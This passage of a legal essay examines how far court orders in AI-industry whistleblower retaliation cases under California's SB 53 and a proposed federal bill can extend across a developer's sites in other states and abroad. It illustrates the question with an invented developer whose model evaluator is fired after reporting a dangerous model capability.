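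The court's duty to weigh the chilling effect also applies only to temporary relief. After a final decision, the court may issue a permanent injunction if that is just and proper, but the act does not require it to consider the effect on colleagues again. An employee who wants a permanent order covering other sites should therefore present her evidence about colleagues there again.

An injunction under SB 53 stays in force during an appeal, so a developer appealing an order that covers four sites must comply at all four in the meantime. Judges would therefore usually be wiser to start with an order protecting the researcher and preserving records at every site, and to decide on wider changes after trial.

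### The federal bill's remedy clause

The list of remedies in the U.S. Senate bill ends with "any other appropriate remedy with respect to the violation". The Secretary of Labor would choose that remedy in a complaint, and the judge would choose it in a lawsuit. The wording resembles "other appropriate relief" in the Occupational Safety and Health Act. In the Central Transport case, one judge accepted that phrase as a possible basis for an order covering every freight terminal with similar hazards.

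The federal bill is a weaker basis for such an order. Its words "with respect to the violation" tie the remedy to the violation, and the older act's version of that phrase lacks them. The bill also presents the whole list of remedies as relief for "a covered individual prevailing", and it defines the violation as discrimination against an individual because of what she did. It therefore describes retaliation as a wrong to one person, unlike a faulty forklift, which endangers everyone near it.

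An employee's lawyer could answer that reinstatement, double back pay and damages already repair the wrong to her, so the last item must refer to something wider. But it can have a purpose without reaching her colleagues, such as letting a court order the company to correct her personnel file or give her an honest reference. If a headquarters rule caused her dismissal, she could still argue that no remedy for the violation is complete while the rule remains.

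The Labor Department might also be able to enforce the aviation whistleblower law's duty to "abate the violation". The bill applies that law's procedure to complaints, except where the bill's own remedy clause provides otherwise, and it is unclear whether this preserves the duty. The phrase could also be read narrowly.

Congress could remove most of this doubt with one sentence authorising the Secretary or the court to change any policy or practice that contributed to the retaliation, at every workplace in the United States where the employer applies it. An employee who found an unlawful central rule would then not have to argue over the meaning of "appropriate". The wording would not help an employee who proved only that a local manager had a grudge.

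### Employees in other states and abroad

State whistleblower laws do not automatically protect everyone who works for a California company. LawAI reads California's Labor Code as covering only employees whose contracts are governed by California law. Courts have sometimes used another test. In *Ward v. United Airlines* (2020), a case about the code's wage-statement rules, the California Supreme Court looked mainly at where employees worked and, if they did not do most of their work in any one state, at where they were based.

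No known ruling applies either test to SB 53's whistleblower clauses. An engineer who does all her work for a San Francisco team from her home in Nevada could pass one test and fail the other if her contract specifies California law.

An American court can order a company before it to act, or stop acting, outside the court's territory, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Steele v. Bulova Watch* (1952). A judge in San Francisco could therefore order a developer's headquarters to stop sending a contract to its New York staff. A legal reason for that order is harder to find. If SB 53 does not protect the New York staff, their interests are a weak reason, and the employee bringing the case would have to show that her own protection depends on the change.

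Employees elsewhere may have their own claims. Those in New York could use section 740, which covers some dangers that break no law. Tennessee's main law for private employees protects those fired solely for refusing to take part in illegal activities or to stay silent about them. A technician at a Tennessee data centre who reports a danger that breaks no law therefore has much less protection than a colleague in the same job in New York. S. 1792 would narrow that difference.

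American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. In *Carnero v. Boston Scientific* (2006), a federal appeals court applied this presumption to the whistleblower clause of Sarbanes-Oxley and rejected a claim by an Argentine who had worked for the company's subsidiaries in Latin America. S. 1792 doesn't mention staff abroad, so courts would probably read it the same way.

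A researcher in London would rely on British law. An employment tribunal can award her compensation and order reinstatement if she lost her job, but it does not normally redesign her employer's complaints system. Her legal employer may be a British subsidiary of an American developer. An American injunction binds the company that lost the case, its officers and agents, and others who knowingly act with them. It doesn't bind a subsidiary merely because the two companies share a name.

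### The case for a site-limited remedy

The main argument for limiting an order to one site is that such an order matches what the employee proved. Evidence about one manager in San Francisco reveals little about a manager in New York whom nobody has accused. Under *CASA*, a plaintiff who wants a broader remedy needs a stronger case for it. The best reply is that retaliation at one site can be caused by someone elsewhere in the company. If the San Francisco manager followed an instruction from the chief executive, the evidence also concerns the chief executive and everyone who works under him.

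A company-wide order may also be unfair if the company had no chance to defend its conduct at the other sites. Apple made a similar due process complaint when a judge ordered new changes to its rules. The Ninth Circuit rejected it because Epic had asked for those changes, and Apple had called its own witnesses and questioned Epic's at a multi-day hearing. An employee can likewise answer the objection if she asks for a company-wide order at the start and the company can present evidence about every site. The objection is much stronger if she waits until after the trial to ask.

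A further reason for restraint is that requiring an outsider to approve every dismissal at every site would slow the removal of people who really had stolen secrets or harassed colleagues. At an AI developer, each additional reviewer may also see unpublished test results that could help someone misuse a model, though a reviewer who checks how the company treats complaints rarely needs access to the model itself. These are good reasons to avoid the heaviest measures where nobody has proved a violation, but they don't justify withholding a notice, which costs almost nothing to post.

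Finally, an instruction may suit one office and not another. An order to send every complaint to a new central team in California would be hard to reconcile with the European Commission's view that larger subsidiaries must run their own channels and investigations. The usual solution is to exempt any office where local law requires something different. This protects the company from contradictory duties but still binds American offices that face no conflict.

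### The case for a company-wide remedy

If one person or document causes harm at several offices, an order limited to one office leaves the cause in place. This problem may be especially likely at AI developers, because a few people at headquarters often decide when to launch a model and what staff may tell outsiders. The company can cite the Beverly nursing home cases to argue that central organisation alone does not justify a wider order, and that an employee must show that the central decision-makers contributed to the retaliation.

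Employees also change where they work. If a court orders a developer to protect safety reports only in its San Francisco office, the researcher who won that order loses its protection when she transfers to New York or starts working from home, even though she has the same employer and perhaps the same manager. In *CASA*, several states made a similar point about families who cross state lines, arguing that an order with geographical gaps would be unworkable. The Supreme Court left the lower courts to decide whether a narrower order would be enough.

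For a single researcher, an order forbidding the company to punish her for the report at any office would be enough, and it would not have to cover anyone else. Employees' moves between offices are a stronger argument for a wider order when whole teams work across several sites. If six evaluators on one team, two in each of three cities, test the same model, an order for one city would protect two of them and leave the other four unsure what would happen if they spoke up.

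A company-wide order could spare employees at each site from having to prove the same facts again, but a mistaken one would bind everyone. The U.S. Supreme Court recognised in *Califano* that a class-action injunction can prevent repetitive litigation. It also saw value in letting several courts consider the same question on different facts, and warned judges to make sure that nationwide relief was appropriate.

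The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *CASA* that someone who brings a later case may be able to rely on an issue that the defendant has already lost. This rule can be used against a private company, but not against the federal government. If a judge has found that headquarters told managers to identify anonymous reporters, a second employee in New York might not have to prove it again.

A later employee still needs to know that the ruling exists, find a lawyer and risk her career. If the first employee had to go to arbitration, there may be no public finding for her to use. Repeated litigation is therefore a burden on AI employees, but it justifies a wider order only if their cases would depend on the same facts.

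### Orders between one site and the whole company

A court can match the reach of its order to the level at which the company made the decision. The order would cover one team if the team leader acted alone, or the whole research division, even across three cities, if the head of research approved the dismissal. This ties the order more closely to the cause of the harm than defining it by site does. But a senior manager's approval can be misleading, because she may have relied on a false account of the reasons for the dismissal. Before extending an order to her whole division, a court should ask whether she knew about the employee's report or had set the rule that led to the punishment.

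Alternatively, the court could impose full duties at the first site and have an independent reviewer sample complaints from the others before it decides whether to extend the order. If the reviewer found the same practice at other sites, the employee could ask the court to extend the duties to them, and the company could contest the findings at a hearing.

Even an audit order affects sites where nobody has proved a violation, so the employee still needs some reason to suspect a shared cause. The audit should also look at more than dismissals. Staff at an office with no complaints may be content or afraid, and the reviewer would have to ask them in confidence. If the employee can get the same records through ordinary evidence-gathering before trial, as the judge allowed in the Central Transport case, that is better because the court will have the facts before it writes the order.

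Some complaints will be too technical for a judge to assess. In the Apple case, the Ninth Circuit suggested that the trial judge consider a technical committee to help decide what fee Apple could fairly charge. A court could appoint a similar committee to judge whether a developer properly investigated a warning about a model's abilities. Its members would need relevant expertise and could have no financial interest in the developer or its rivals. Such people may be hard to find in so small a field.

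A monitor can check that the company obeys the order, but should not stay indefinitely. The order at Millstone had no end date, so the operator did not know when the oversight would stop. A better order would set an end date for the monitor's term, perhaps 18 months away, and let the court extend it only if specific problems remained. The company could also ask a federal court to end the order early after a significant change in the facts or the law.

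The court should base that decision on confidential surveys as well as the number of complaints, since the monitor would have very little data if a company received only a few reports a year.

### One developer and three findings

Larkfield, an invented AI developer, has 800 workers at its San Francisco headquarters, 250 in New York, 120 in London who work for a British subsidiary, and 30 at a data centre in Tennessee. It is a frontier developer under SB 53. A covered employee who evaluates models in San Francisco warns the head of research that one model gives expert help with making a pathogen. Three weeks later she loses her job. She sues under SB 53 in a California court, asks for her job back, and wins.

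**A local manager acted alone.** The court finds that her team leader dismissed her because the warning embarrassed him. He told the personnel department that she had missed deadlines, and the staff there believed him. The court can order the company to reinstate her, correct her file, and have someone else approve his disciplinary decisions in San Francisco for a year, but it has no good reason to order anything at other sites.

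The result could change if the team leader also supervised evaluators in New York by video. SB 53 probably doesn't cover those evaluators, so the court would have difficulty protecting them directly. Larkfield would still be sensible to apply the same check to them, since the team leader has already lied once to get rid of a critic.

All 1,200 Larkfield employees signed a clause that forbids them to speak to any authority without the legal department's permission, and the company dismissed the evaluator for breaking it. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to enter into such a contract with a covered employee, so Larkfield broke the law each time a covered employee in California signed, whether or not it enforced the clause against them. The court has a strong basis for ordering Larkfield to stop using the clause with these employees and to write to each of them. Section 1102.5 separately prohibits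 policies that prevent other Californian staff from reporting illegality.

If the contract applies California law to all American employees, then on LawAI's reading, covered employees in New York and Tennessee could argue that SB 53 protects them too. Larkfield would answer that a choice-of-law clause governs disputes about the contract and cannot extend a state's employment law to more people. In London, British law already voids any contract clause to the extent that it prevents a protected disclosure. Staff there may not know this, so a letter telling them would still be useful.

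The evaluator may not be the best person to challenge the clause across the company. If the clause also blocks reports to the SEC, the SEC could require Larkfield to contact the people across the United States who signed it, as KBR had to, without bringing a separate case for each office.

Two investigators in San Francisco receive all reports from the four sites. According to their log, in two years they gave the executive in charge of launches the names of 17 of the 22 people who filed reports. Six of the 17 worked outside California. The evaluator was one of the 11 who worked in California, and the executive told her team leader to dismiss her.

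This is the court's best reason for an order that affects every site. The evaluator is returning to work, and her next warning will go to the same two investigators. To protect her, the court can forbid them to reveal reporters' names to anyone involved in launches and have a monitor check the log each quarter. The order changes conduct in San Francisco, where the investigators work, but it benefits employees in all four places.

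Reopening the six complaints from outside California would be harder to justify. Those employees would have to show what happened to them, under the law that applies where they work. The log would be good evidence that Larkfield knew who had complained, but it would not prove that any of them suffered for it.

No court has tested these combinations, so the table gives the likely result of the evaluator's case under SB 53.

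| Finding | San Francisco | New York | Tennessee | London | Evidence of central control needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A local manager acted alone | Reinstatement, corrected file, check on his decisions | No order | No order | No order | None |
| A company-wide contract silenced staff | End the clause and write to those who signed | Possible for covered employees if their contracts choose California law | Same as New York | Letter possible, but British law already voids the clause for protected disclosures | The standard contract, its author, and a list of who signed |
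| A central office handled every complaint | New confidentiality rules and a monitor for the office | Benefits from the new rules, but past complaints need separate proof | Same as New York | Benefits if its reports still go to San Francisco | The log, the executive's messages, and reports from several sites handled the same way |

The remedy for the central office also depends on whether the evaluator wants her job back. If she takes money instead, she will make no more reports to the two investigators, and Larkfield can argue that changing their rules would not help her. This would be a serious objection in a federal court, where someone seeking an injunction must normally show a risk of future harm. A lawyer who wants to reform the office should therefore ask for reinstatement or find a current employee willing to join the case.
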